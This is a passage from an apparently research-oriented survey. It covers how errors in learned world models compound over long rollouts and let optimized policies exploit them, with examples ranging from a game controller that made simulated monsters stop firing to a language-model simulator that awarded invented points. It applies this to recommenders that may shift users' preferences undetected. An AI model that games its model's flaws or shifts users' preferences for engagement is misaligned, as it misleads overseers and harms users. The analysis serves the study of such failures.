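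With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, or 1% of the scale, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 11.8 |

When the constant $L$ is below 1, users drift back toward their usual tastes. Old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$. If $L$ is above 1, changes in taste can reinforce themselves, so a small difference between two readers can widen with every step. For $L = 1.2$, the bound is larger than the whole scale from the 17th step on and no longer limits the possible error.

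Real preferences can't leave the scale, but self-reinforcing change can still put a prediction at the wrong end of it. Suppose readers have a tipping point at 0.5, and each step multiplies a reader's distance from that point by 1.2 until the reader reaches 0 or 1. A reader who starts at 0.49 reaches 0 after 22 steps, while a rollout that starts the same reader at 0.51 reaches 1. The initial error was only 0.02, and the rollout followed the true rule exactly at every step.

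The bound also assumes that a single $\varepsilon$ covers every state, which is optimistic when some states hardly appear in the logs. Suppose instead that real users stay in well-covered states, and that the model's one-step error is $\varepsilon$ there and rises by $c$ for each unit of distance that the rollout has strayed from the real user. Splitting the error at $f(\hat x_t)$ this time gives

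$$e_{t+1} \le |\hat f(\hat x_t) - f(\hat x_t)| + |f(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)| \le (L + c)\,e_t + \varepsilon ,$$

where $L$ now belongs to the true rule. With $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, the growth factor is 1.2. The real readers drift back to their usual tastes, but the bound grows as fast as it does for self-reinforcing change, because each error takes the rollout to a state where the next prediction is worse.

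### From wrong states to wrong scores

Training compares policies by their total reward, so we need to know how far these errors can distort that total. The horizon is often set with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward by another factor of $\gamma$ at each step. The weights add up to $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

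Kearns and Singh bounded the distortion in 2002 with a result known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, from any starting state, and $\rho$ the largest error in one step's reward. In terms of $h$, the lemma says that for every policy the predicted and true totals differ by at most

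$$h\rho + h(h-1)\,\delta .$$

A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, but an error about the next state can affect every later reward, so this term grows almost with the square of the horizon. With $h = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the term is 99, while the largest possible total reward is 100.

Lobel and Parr show that this overstates the damage. The standard proof lets the model misplace a further $\delta$ of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a share $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. The resulting bound is

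$$h - \frac{(1-\rho)\,h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta} ,$$

and they construct a pair of processes that reaches it exactly. For the same numbers, and with correct rewards, it gives about 50 instead of 99. A model that is never more than 1% wrong about the next step can still be wrong about half of the largest possible total.

The reward term $\rho$ may be close to zero if the reward is a recorded click or purchase. But a preference-shift penalty comes from the same kind of learned network as the rollout, so $\rho$ can be largest for users whose preferences have moved, who are the users the penalty is meant to protect.

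*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls error that grows with the square of the horizon a major issue in model learning. It attributes the problem mainly to training unconstrained models on prediction accuracy alone, and gives limiting the model's Lipschitz constant as one remedy. Asadi and colleagues report that such a limit benefits neural network models. In models of preference change, however, the limit could hide the shifts that designers want to detect. For the readers with a tipping point at 0.5, a model forced to a constant of 0.9 might predict a return toward 0.5. If a reader starts at 0.6, the model predicts 0.59 for the next step when the true value is 0.62, an error of 0.03. After nine steps, the real reader is at 1, while the rollout has fallen to about 0.54. The rollout is stable, but a penalty computed from it would miss almost the whole shift.

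### When the policy chooses which errors accumulate

These errors build up under any policy, optimized or not. The theorem of Asadi and colleagues concerns a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Exploitation begins when training selects actions by their predicted results.

An invented example shows how much selection can add to the total error. Suppose old errors neither shrink nor grow ($L = 1$), and at each step the model overstates or understates the outcome by 0.01, with equal probability and independently of other steps. Under a fixed sequence of slates, the errors partly cancel, and after 100 steps their total is typically about 0.1, with either sign equally likely. Now suppose the policy chooses at each step between two slates that are truly equal, with independent errors, and takes the one with the higher prediction. It picks an overestimate three times out of four, as in Smith and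 Winkler's example of two equal options, so the average error is +0.005 per step and the expected total after 100 steps is an overestimate of 0.5.

A longer horizon also increases the number of policies that an optimizer might select. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If only the next reward matters and each state has a single best immediate action, there is one such policy. As the horizon grows, no policy leaves this set, and under mild conditions the set eventually contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The paper compares planning over a long horizon to using an overly flexible statistical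 model, which can fit the random noise in a small sample.

Their bound on the loss from planning in a learned model shows the two costs. Let $h^*$ be the effective horizon that the designer cares about and $h$ the one used for planning. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $n$ observations of every state and action, the loss is at most

$$(h^* - h) + 2h^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_h|}{p}}$$

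with probability at least $1-p$, where $|\Pi_h|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon $h$. The first part is the cost of ignoring later rewards. The second is the cost of trusting the model, and it rises with the horizon and falls with more data.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They fitted each model to between 5 and 50 logged sequences of ten random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose as they added data but stayed below 0.65. That is an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the true discount factor. They could also choose the planning discount factor fairly well by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the logs and testing the resulting policies on a model fitted to the rest.

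Short horizons might work less well for preference change than they did in this experiment, for two reasons. First, each action in the random problems can lead to half of all states, so the situation changes completely within a few steps and there is little slow change for a short horizon to miss. Second, the logged actions were random, so the held-out data had a fair chance of covering whatever the new policy did. A platform's logs may not provide that coverage.

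In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) separated model error from the other effects of long rollouts. They ran the same algorithm on five simulated control tasks, once with a learned model and once with the simulator's true dynamics, using rollouts of 1 to 30 steps. With the true dynamics, longer rollouts generally sped up learning, but the gains flattened after five or ten steps, and two tasks did slightly worse at 30. With the learned model, results varied by task, but rollouts longer than three or five steps hurt learning on most of them. At 30 steps, the algorithm could not learn to make a simulated two-legged runner run. These errors arose even though the algorithm kept collecting new experience from the simulator and refitting its model. A penalty trained only on old logs would not be corrected this way.

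### Almost any imperfect model can reverse a ranking

The bounds so far limit how wrong a score can be. For choosing a policy, the order of the scores matters more than their accuracy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, builds its definition of model exploitation on that order. A model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

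$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) ,$$

where $J$ and $\hat J$ are again the true and predicted scores. In reality $\pi$ is better, but anyone who relies on the model will choose $\pi'$. In the earlier example of moderate and extreme users, the policy that converts half the moderates and the policy in the logs form such a pair, although there the error lay in the penalty and not in the predicted conversions.

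A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same score, and equivalent to reality if it ranks all policies in the true order. The main theorem is that every model that is neither trivial nor equivalent to reality is exploitable, provided that reality itself is not trivial and the set of policies contains some policy together with every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

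The proof uses small changes to a policy. At each policy, the true and predicted scores each have a direction of steepest increase. Unless these directions coincide, some small change raises the predicted score and lowers the true one, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. The paper shows that if the directions coincide throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere. This holds because, with finitely many states and actions, each score is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, and the values of such a function in a small region determine its values everywhere else.

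Restricting the search to good policies doesn't prevent reversals, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable score. It applies to nearly deterministic policies too. It doesn't cover finite lists of policies, and the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees safety for them. For reward hacking, where the reward is wrong but the transitions are right, an earlier result guarantees that some imperfect but safe reward exists for almost any finite list of policies. No such guarantee holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample is mild, though. All transition models in that task rank the three available policies identically, so no imperfect but safe model exists because none can go wrong.

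The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference between the two policies is large enough to matter. A model that ranks a policy worth 50.00 above one worth 50.01 is exploitable by this definition, even though no designer would care about the difference.

### How far ahead a given accuracy allows

The paper therefore adds a tolerance $\tau$. Under the relaxed definition, a model is exploitable only if the truth favors $\pi$ by more than $\tau$ while the model favors $\pi'$ by more than $\tau$. Such a pair requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than $2\tau$, so its error on at least one of them must exceed $\tau$. If Lobel and Parr's bound keeps every error at or below $\tau$, no such pair exists. Solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon

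$$H(\tau,\delta) = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2} ,$$

the longest effective horizon at which the model's accuracy alone rules out reversals larger than $\tau$.

For a tolerance of 1, the most reward a policy can earn in a single step, the effective horizon is $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the worst-case error. An error of 0.01 allows 11 steps, 0.001 allows about 33, and 0.0001 allows 101. Accepting larger reversals lengthens the horizon somewhat. At an error of 0.01, raising the tolerance from 1 to 10 extends it from 11 steps to about 37.

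A two-state example in the paper shows that no better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. On a platform, the two states could be a user who is active, which earns 1 per step, and a user who has left permanently, which earns 0. One kind of slate keeps all active users, and the other drives away a share $\delta$ of them at each step. The model swaps the effects of the two slates. With $\delta = 0.01$ and an effective horizon of 11, always showing the slate that keeps users earns 11, and always showing the other earns 10. The model predicts the reverse, so the reversal is exactly 1, and it is larger at any longer horizon.

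Most models will do better than this worst case, and an inaccurate model may be harmless. The paper computes the actual reversals in a small example with three states and an effective horizon of 10, where policies differ only in one probability. A model that misplaced up to 14% of the probability caused no reversal, although its accuracy alone guaranteed only that no reversal would exceed 5.58. A model that misplaced up to 64% caused a reversal of 4.35, but one that misplaced up to 81% caused a reversal of only 0.66, because its errors did less to change the order of the policies.

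Some of the theorem's assumptions fail for preference-shift penalties. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states that the policy observes in full, whereas preferences are continuous and hidden. The safe-horizon formula also assumes that the model and reality share the same reward function, which isn't true when the penalty is computed from predicted preferences. Putting the reward error $\rho$ back into Lobel and Parr's bound shortens the safe horizon. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is 101 steps when the rewards are exact, about 62 steps with a reward error of 0.01, and about 10 with an error of 0.1. With an error of 0.1, better predictions of how users' preferences change would hardly lengthen the horizon, because errors in the penalty use up nearly all of the tolerance.

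### What the accuracy costs in data

The error $\delta$ in these results is the largest error over all states and actions, so high average accuracy on the logs does not guarantee a small $\delta$. Suppose that a certain kind of slate moves users with a certain preference to a new state with probability 50%. An estimate of this probability from $n$ observations has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes 2,500 observations of that one combination of preference and slate, 0.001 takes 250,000, and 0.0001 takes 25 million.

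Ten levels of preference and six kinds of slate make 60 combinations, so 2,500 observations of each come to 150,000 in total. This is still too few for a worst-case guarantee, because about a third of estimates miss by more than one standard error. To be 95% confident that all 60 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, the platform would need about 28,000 observations of each combination. Rare combinations take many more interactions to observe. If users with some extreme preference account for one in a thousand interactions, and the platform shows them all six kinds of slate equally often, collecting 2,500 observations of one combination takes 15 million interactions.

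The safe horizon grows with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, and $\delta$ shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the horizon grows roughly with the fourth root of that number. Doubling the horizon takes about 16 times as many observations.

Neural networks need less data than this count suggests when they can generalize from common users to rare ones, but errors in this generalization are hard to detect without observing rare users. The count is also based on recording preferences directly. The platform has to infer them from choices, so each observation provides less information.

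### Slow shifts need long rollouts

In robotics and games, researchers usually limit compounding error by keeping rollouts short and starting them from states in the real data. This suits tasks where a few steps are enough to tell whether an action was good. But preference change can be slow, so a short rollout may show little of it. If a feed moves a user by 0.01 per session on the 0 to 1 scale, the shift is 0.05 after 5 sessions, which is easy to dismiss, and 0.5 after 50.

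A short horizon can also reverse the ranking of policies, even when the model is perfect. Suppose the feed that causes this drift gains 0.05 more engagement per session than one that causes none, and the penalty in each session equals the user's distance from the starting preference. Over 5 sessions the feed gains 0.25 and incurs a penalty of 0.15, so training with a five-session horizon would select it. Over 50 sessions it gains 2.5 and incurs a penalty of 12.75, so the feed without drift is much better. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study this loss for accurate models and show that its size depends on features of the rewards and transitions. By the same reasoning, the loss should be larger where an action's effects accumulate than where they fade quickly.

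A longer rollout makes drift easier to see when errors are independent from session to session, but not when they all go in the same direction. With $L = 1$ and an error size of 0.01 per session, independent errors typically total 0.07 after 50 sessions, so a drift of 0.5 stands out clearly. Errors in the same direction can total 0.5, and the rollout may then show no change in the user. A model that predicts too little change for every rare kind of user makes errors in the same direction, so extending the rollout adds error as fast as it adds drift.

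Under the safe-horizon formula, planning further ahead requires a more accurate model, and therefore more data. With a tolerance of 1, an effective horizon of 6 steps requires a worst-case error of 0.04, and getting a standard error of that size takes about 156 observations of each combination of state and action. An effective horizon of 51 steps requires an error of 0.0004, which takes about 1.6 million observations of each combination.

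Hidden preferences are another reason to plan over short horizons. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) supports planning over shorter horizons, especially when the system can't observe the full state. A designer concerned only with engagement might accept that advice, but a short-horizon policy can still change users as a side effect, and a penalty with the same short horizon will capture little of that change.

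Designers could instead vary the horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the error is smaller. In its experiments, the method learned policies significantly more efficiently than the baselines did. It needs real transitions to learn where the model is wrong. Applied to a platform's logs, it would allow long rollouts for users with common, stable tastes but only short ones for users moving toward an extreme, even though the penalty is most needed to catch those users' slow shifts.

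A model could also predict preferences 50 sessions ahead in a single step, so that no prediction feeds into another. But fitting such a model requires data from users who have spent 50 sessions with feeds like the new policy's, and if nobody has deployed that policy, the logs may contain no such users.

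## What did experiments in model-based reinforcement learning find?

Model-based reinforcement learning uses a learned model to train a policy or choose its actions, usually in a video game or with a simulated robot. Researchers can run the finished policy in the original game or simulator and compare its real score with the score the model predicted. Their experiments show how large the gap can become and what reduces it. In some experiments, policies did not appear to exploit the model's errors, and one kind of failure persisted even with a perfect model.

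### A game in which the monsters stopped shooting

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned copy of a video game. The player dodges fireballs that monsters throw from the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The policy was a small linear controller with 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolutionary search tested many settings of these weights inside the model and kept adjusting them toward the settings that kept the player alive longest.

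In early runs, the search found movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the right movement made it disappear. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the model was only approximate and did not keep the number of monsters right. The controller also received the model's internal state, which players of the real game cannot see, so the search could find movements that manipulated that state directly.

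Their remedy was to make the model more random. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
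| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than chance.

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the controller did. The predicted distribution had separate peaks for firing and not firing, and sampling at such a low temperature never reached the peak where fireballs form. The controller therefore had no danger to avoid in training and did not need to find a flaw in the model. At 1.00, fireballs appeared, but the controller's score was still 277 steps higher in the model than in the real game. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the score in the model was 174 steps lower.

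Randomness helps because an exploit often depends on the model responding in exactly the right way many times in a row. If a trick needs 20 such responses and each has a probability of 0.99, it works 82% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, it works only 12% of the time. Randomness does much less harm to a controller that keeps well clear of fireballs. But too much randomness makes the game so hard that the controller learns little, which is why the real score fell again at 1.30.

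A designer who saw only the scores in the model would have picked a temperature of 0.10, which produced the worst controller in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best setting by playing the real game. Scores varied widely from game to game, with standard deviations above 500 steps at temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15, so the exact optimum is uncertain. This variation is too small to explain the low scores at low temperatures.

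### Several models and short rollouts

Another early defense was to train an ensemble of several models on the same task. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) credit several earlier papers with showing that ensembles help stop policies from exploiting model errors. One of these is *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018). Janner and colleagues note that Kurutach's group tested on shortened versions of the standard tasks because errors built up over long rollouts.

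An ensemble helps prevent a policy from exploiting model errors when its members make different mistakes. In the method of Janner and colleagues, each member trains on a different random sample of the data, and the simulation picks one member at random for every step. Suppose one of five models wrongly predicts a reward of 10 for some action, and the other four correctly predict 0. The action then earns 2 on average in simulation, so the policy will learn to choose an alternative that all five models correctly predict will earn 3. If all five models share the mistake, the action earns 10 in simulation and the policy will learn to choose it instead.

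Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble of models with short rollouts. Their algorithm repeatedly collects real experience with the current policy, refits the models, and starts many simulations, called branched rollouts, from states in the real data. Each simulation lasts only a few steps, even though a task can last 1,000. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a strong algorithm without a model after 3 million.

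A further experiment varied the rollout length on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The models were accurate enough to simulate 200 steps, but training on rollouts that long gave worse results than using shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

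To check for exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real simulator and compared the total rewards. The two were highly correlated. A high correlation does not rule out a consistent overestimate, but across the tasks the models tended to underestimate real rewards, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. The researchers conclude that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

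This result also depended on fresh data. In a separate test, they fitted a model to one policy's data and measured its error as training changed the policy. The error grew as the policy moved further from that data, but more slowly when the model had been fitted to more data. In the main algorithm, each round of real experience supplied new data that matched the current policy. However, experiments by Palenicek and colleagues showed that refitting alone does not make long rollouts safe.

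### Failure with a perfect model

A policy trained only on old logs has no such supply of fresh data, and short rollouts then cause a separate problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this problem by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. The scores of the strongest existing method fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets, although removing the model's errors should have improved them. The table shows some of these scores, along with those of a remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. Higher scores are better.

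| Robot and dataset | Existing method, learned model | Existing method, true dynamics | Remedy, true dynamics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is how the algorithm accounts for rewards beyond the end of a short rollout. It learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state and action. Training moves a state's value toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. All rollouts start from logged states and stop after the same small number of steps, so some states can appear only at the end of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Training uses their values to update those of earlier states, but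 it never corrects their values because no rollout continues from them.

A numerical example shows how far such an error can spread. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If the value function wrongly assigns 1,000 to one edge-of-reach state, training raises the value of the state before it to $1 + 0.99 \times 1000 = 991$. The value of a state ten steps away rises to about 914. Every state with a route to the edge is now overvalued, and the policy learns to head there. Because one network represents all the values, raising those of nearby states can raise the edge state's value further, and nothing corrects it.

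Sims and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that the policy had found false rewards in the learned model. The simulated rewards would have had to be around $10^8$ to account for the inflated values, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, the policy improved at first, then began to move toward edge-of-reach states, and finally ignored the reward altogether. Correcting the values of those states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states encountered in training, solved the problem.

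Existing methods had avoided the failure by accident. They subtract a penalty where the learned model is uncertain, and both uncertainty and edge-of-reach states tend to occur far from the data. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and the inflated values remain. The proposed remedy trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates disagree most about states whose values have never been trained, so the remedy lowers the values of edge-of-reach states even when the model is perfect.

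This does not overturn the evidence for model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller trained on complete simulated games and used no value function, so it must have failed for a different reason. Janner and colleagues used short rollouts and a value function, but their policy kept acting in the real simulator. The states it reached became starting points for later rollouts, which probably left fewer states permanently at the edge. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are highly accurate on their main benchmark, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. Elsewhere, it may occur together with model exploitation.

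### Invented points in a text adventure

More recent simulators include language models, which can fabricate a reward in the text they generate. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model can learn from its own past attempts at a task. A "teacher" version of the model decides what to do next after seeing a record of earlier attempts, and a "student" version trains to make the same decisions without the record. In some of their experiments on text-adventure games, the same language model also simulated the game, using a different prompt.

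In one simulated game, the teacher tried to dance in a closet. The game replied that dancing was impossible there but still awarded ten points. The teacher's next output treated the points as evidence that silly actions earn points, and its next command was to sing.

Gou and colleagues compared training with different amounts of simulation. Having the record improved performance, and they measured how much of that improvement the student kept after training without it. Averaged over five games, the student kept 84% when the teacher made single decisions from recorded positions, with no simulated replies. It kept 57% when the teacher made two decisions with one simulated reply between them. They tested longer simulations, of up to 100 decisions, on only one of the games. In that game, the student kept 19% with the longer simulations, 68% with one simulated reply and 87% with none.

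In another game, the simulator helped. One simulated reply raised the result from 83% to 171%, meaning that the student outperformed the model that was given the record. Gou and colleagues present the false points as an illustration and don't estimate how often such errors occur.

The teacher was also not trained to maximize the simulated score, so the example shows how a false reward can mislead a policy before any optimization has selected for behavior that earns it. Reinforcement learning on the same simulator would add a further danger by reinforcing whatever behavior triggered the false points.

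### Repairing a model with human judgment

If collecting more real data is too costly or dangerous, people might correct the model by judging its predictions. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing someone two simulated outcomes and asking which is more realistic. They ask about realism because asking which outcome is *better* could reinforce an exploit. In a maze, for example, a simulated route might reach the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a valid route takes seven. Someone asked which route is better may prefer the shorter one, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

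Their method turns these judgments into a training signal for the model. Let $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to outcome $\sigma$. The method assumes that the person picks $\sigma^0$ over $\sigma^1$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0) - \ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}} .$$

Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of passing through the wall and a 40% chance of being stopped. The formula predicts a 40% chance that the person will call being stopped more realistic. If the person does, training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely, which shifts probability from passing through the wall to being stopped.

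A single comparison carries little information, so training a model from scratch took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and chooses questions about the states where an ensemble's predictions differ most.

In tests on mazes of four sizes, each model started with 500 recorded transitions and then received 1,600 labels. On the 10-by-10 maze, accuracy in predicting transitions rose from 87.6% to 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly, and to 97.2% when they targeted uncertain states. In a box-pushing puzzle with 100,000 labels, targeted questions improved the original model, but evenly spread ones made it worse.

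In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics supplied every label without mistakes, and no person took part. The results cover only the models' accuracy and uncertainty, so they don't show that a policy trained in a repaired model would exploit it less.

### A planner that searches less

Another way to limit exploitation is to search the model less. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests a planner that uses a learned model while the robot is acting. At each step, an existing policy proposes five short sequences of actions. The planner makes one small improvement to each, based on the model's predictions, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the robot's new state and plans again. Each decision requires 15 model predictions, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner it replaces.

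On 24 simulated control tasks, this lighter search raised the average normalized score by 20.5% over the same system with the standard planner. The gain required a good starting policy. With a weaker one, the lighter search did better than the policy alone but did not consistently match the standard planner. On some tasks, planning further ahead or making more rounds of improvement lowered the score, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the reason.

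The planner also subtracts a small penalty where its value estimates disagree. Spieler and Behnke removed this penalty from a fully trained system on four tasks. The score fell on three tasks and rose on the fourth, but all these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They attribute the small effect to the accuracy of that system's value estimates. This suggests that the planner had little error to exploit, but the evidence is indirect because the test did not compare predicted scores with real ones. The penalty mattered much more when they also used the planner during training.

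### Predictions for models of preference change

These experiments suggest what to expect when a policy trains against simulated users.

Simulated users who always make their most likely choice should give especially misleading scores. A low temperature removed fireballs from the game, and it would also remove rare reactions, such as that of the one viewer in a hundred who is persuaded by a conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues draw each simulated choice at random, which preserves these reactions if the network gives them realistic probabilities. Adding more randomness should make exploits less dependable, but to find the right amount, a designer would have to know how real users' preferences changed.

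An ensemble of preference models should prevent exploits that depend on errors specific to one network. It should help much less with errors that come from the choice model, because all members share them. Gaps in the logs could also lead all members to the same wrong answer, as with the estimators of extreme users discussed earlier.

Predicted scores should be most accurate in the first few sessions after a real logged history and become less accurate as rollouts get longer. A simulation with known user dynamics could test this by comparing oracle and estimated evaluations at several rollout lengths. Short rollouts would still miss slow shifts in preference.

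Adding a value function to cover later sessions would not safely overcome this limit. Suppose all rollouts last five sessions and start from logged users. Users whose preferences have shifted as far as five sessions allow will appear only at the end of a rollout, so training will never correct their estimated values. The policy may then learn to push users toward those states. A more accurate preference model would not prevent this, and could make it worse if uncertainty about preferences had been keeping the estimated values low.

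If a language model playing the user fabricates an expression of satisfaction, it will probably influence later recommendations, just as the fabricated points led to singing. The risk should generally grow with the number of simulated replies, but there will probably be exceptions, since a simulated reply helped in one game.

Human judgments should correct a preference model more efficiently if people concentrate on the kinds of users for whom its predictions are least certain. This assumes the judges can recognize a wrong prediction. Anyone can see that a maze piece cannot pass through a wall, but it is much harder to tell whether twenty articles would have changed a particular reader's mind.

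A system that makes small changes to a good existing policy and updates its estimates after every real response should exploit fewer errors than one that trains a new policy entirely in simulation. But a preference-shift penalty applies during training, which is when Spieler and Behnke found their own penalty mattered most.

### Where the analogy is weak

Researchers can measure a robot's position after every step and use each trial to correct the model, but users' preferences stay hidden even after deployment. If a platform released a policy and refitted its models, it could use the new data to check whether users had clicked as predicted, but not whether their preferences had changed as predicted. Refitting would therefore correct the engagement term more reliably than the penalty. If a policy raised engagement by changing users' preferences, the new data could make it look more successful.

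Failure is also much easier to notice in a game. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller scored 2,086 in the model but died after 193 steps in the actual game. A policy that shifts people's preferences may keep real engagement as high as predicted, in which case the platform would not detect the problem by monitoring engagement.

A simulated robot follows the same rules in every trial, and researchers can return it to the same starting state repeatedly. They can't reset a person to test a second feed, and people differ from one another. Because people differ, a model may predict the average shift in preferences correctly and still be wrong about the harm. Suppose it predicts that a feed will move every user by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but nine users in ten don't move and the tenth moves the whole way. The predicted average is correct. But if the penalty is the square of each user's shift, to weight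 large changes more heavily, the predicted penalty is 0.01 per user and the true average is 0.1.

In other respects, the robot experiments may exaggerate the danger. A walking robot can fall after a small mistake, but a reader's tastes may drift back after an unusual week. The hardest robot tasks also require a policy to set 61 numbers at every step, which leaves many combinations where a model could be wrong. The recommender in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues chooses among only six kinds of slate, though a policy on a real platform with a large catalog would have far more choices.

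The largest difference between the game and a platform with real users is that a failed game can be restarted. Ha and Schmidhuber could therefore test five controllers in the real game and keep the best. A platform that did the same with its users might change their beliefs or preferences in ways it could not reverse.

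## What happened when a preference-shift penalty was computed from a learned model?

Carroll and colleagues (2022) appear to be the only researchers who have published an experiment in which they computed a preference-shift penalty from a learned model and checked it against the users' true dynamics. They trained recommenders with and without the penalty, some on the simulated users themselves and some on a learned model of them, and scored the results on both the simulated users and the model.

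### Users who adapt to the feed they expect

The simulation places preferences and items on a circle and measures engagement by the cosine of the angle between them, as in the earlier news example. Users' preferences start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. A slate is a mix of items, described by the share pointing in each direction.

After each slate, a user expects future slates to resemble it, but with the common items even more common. The expected shares are proportional to the cubes of the actual ones, so a slate with 60% of one kind of item and 40% of another leads the user to expect about 77% and 23%. The simulation then draws the user's next preferences at random, favoring those that would make the expected slates more engaging. The rule adapts an economic theory in which people choose preferences that are convenient to hold.

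Users also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. Consistency has one peak at 80° and another, four times as high, at 270°. Consistent users pick items that suit them better, so they generate more engagement. Under random recommendations, most users drift toward 80°, which is 50° from where they started. A policy can get more engagement by moving them 140° the other way, to 270°. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in this incentive and say that real settings may not always have it.

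The logs contain 10,000 interactions of ten steps each, with 7,500 used to train the networks and 2,500 to test them. In half of the interactions, the logging policy picked each slate at random from 72 kinds, each concentrated around one direction. In the other half, a second policy showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and one of the 72 kinds the rest of the time. The paper calls half of the data goal-directed, but as described, neither policy took the user into account, so the logs contain no data from a recommender that pursued engagement.

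The new policies chose among six broad slates, spaced about 60° apart. Long-horizon policies used a discount factor of 0.99, and myopic policies used 0. Each training run took less than half an hour on a laptop.

### With the true dynamics, the penalty worked

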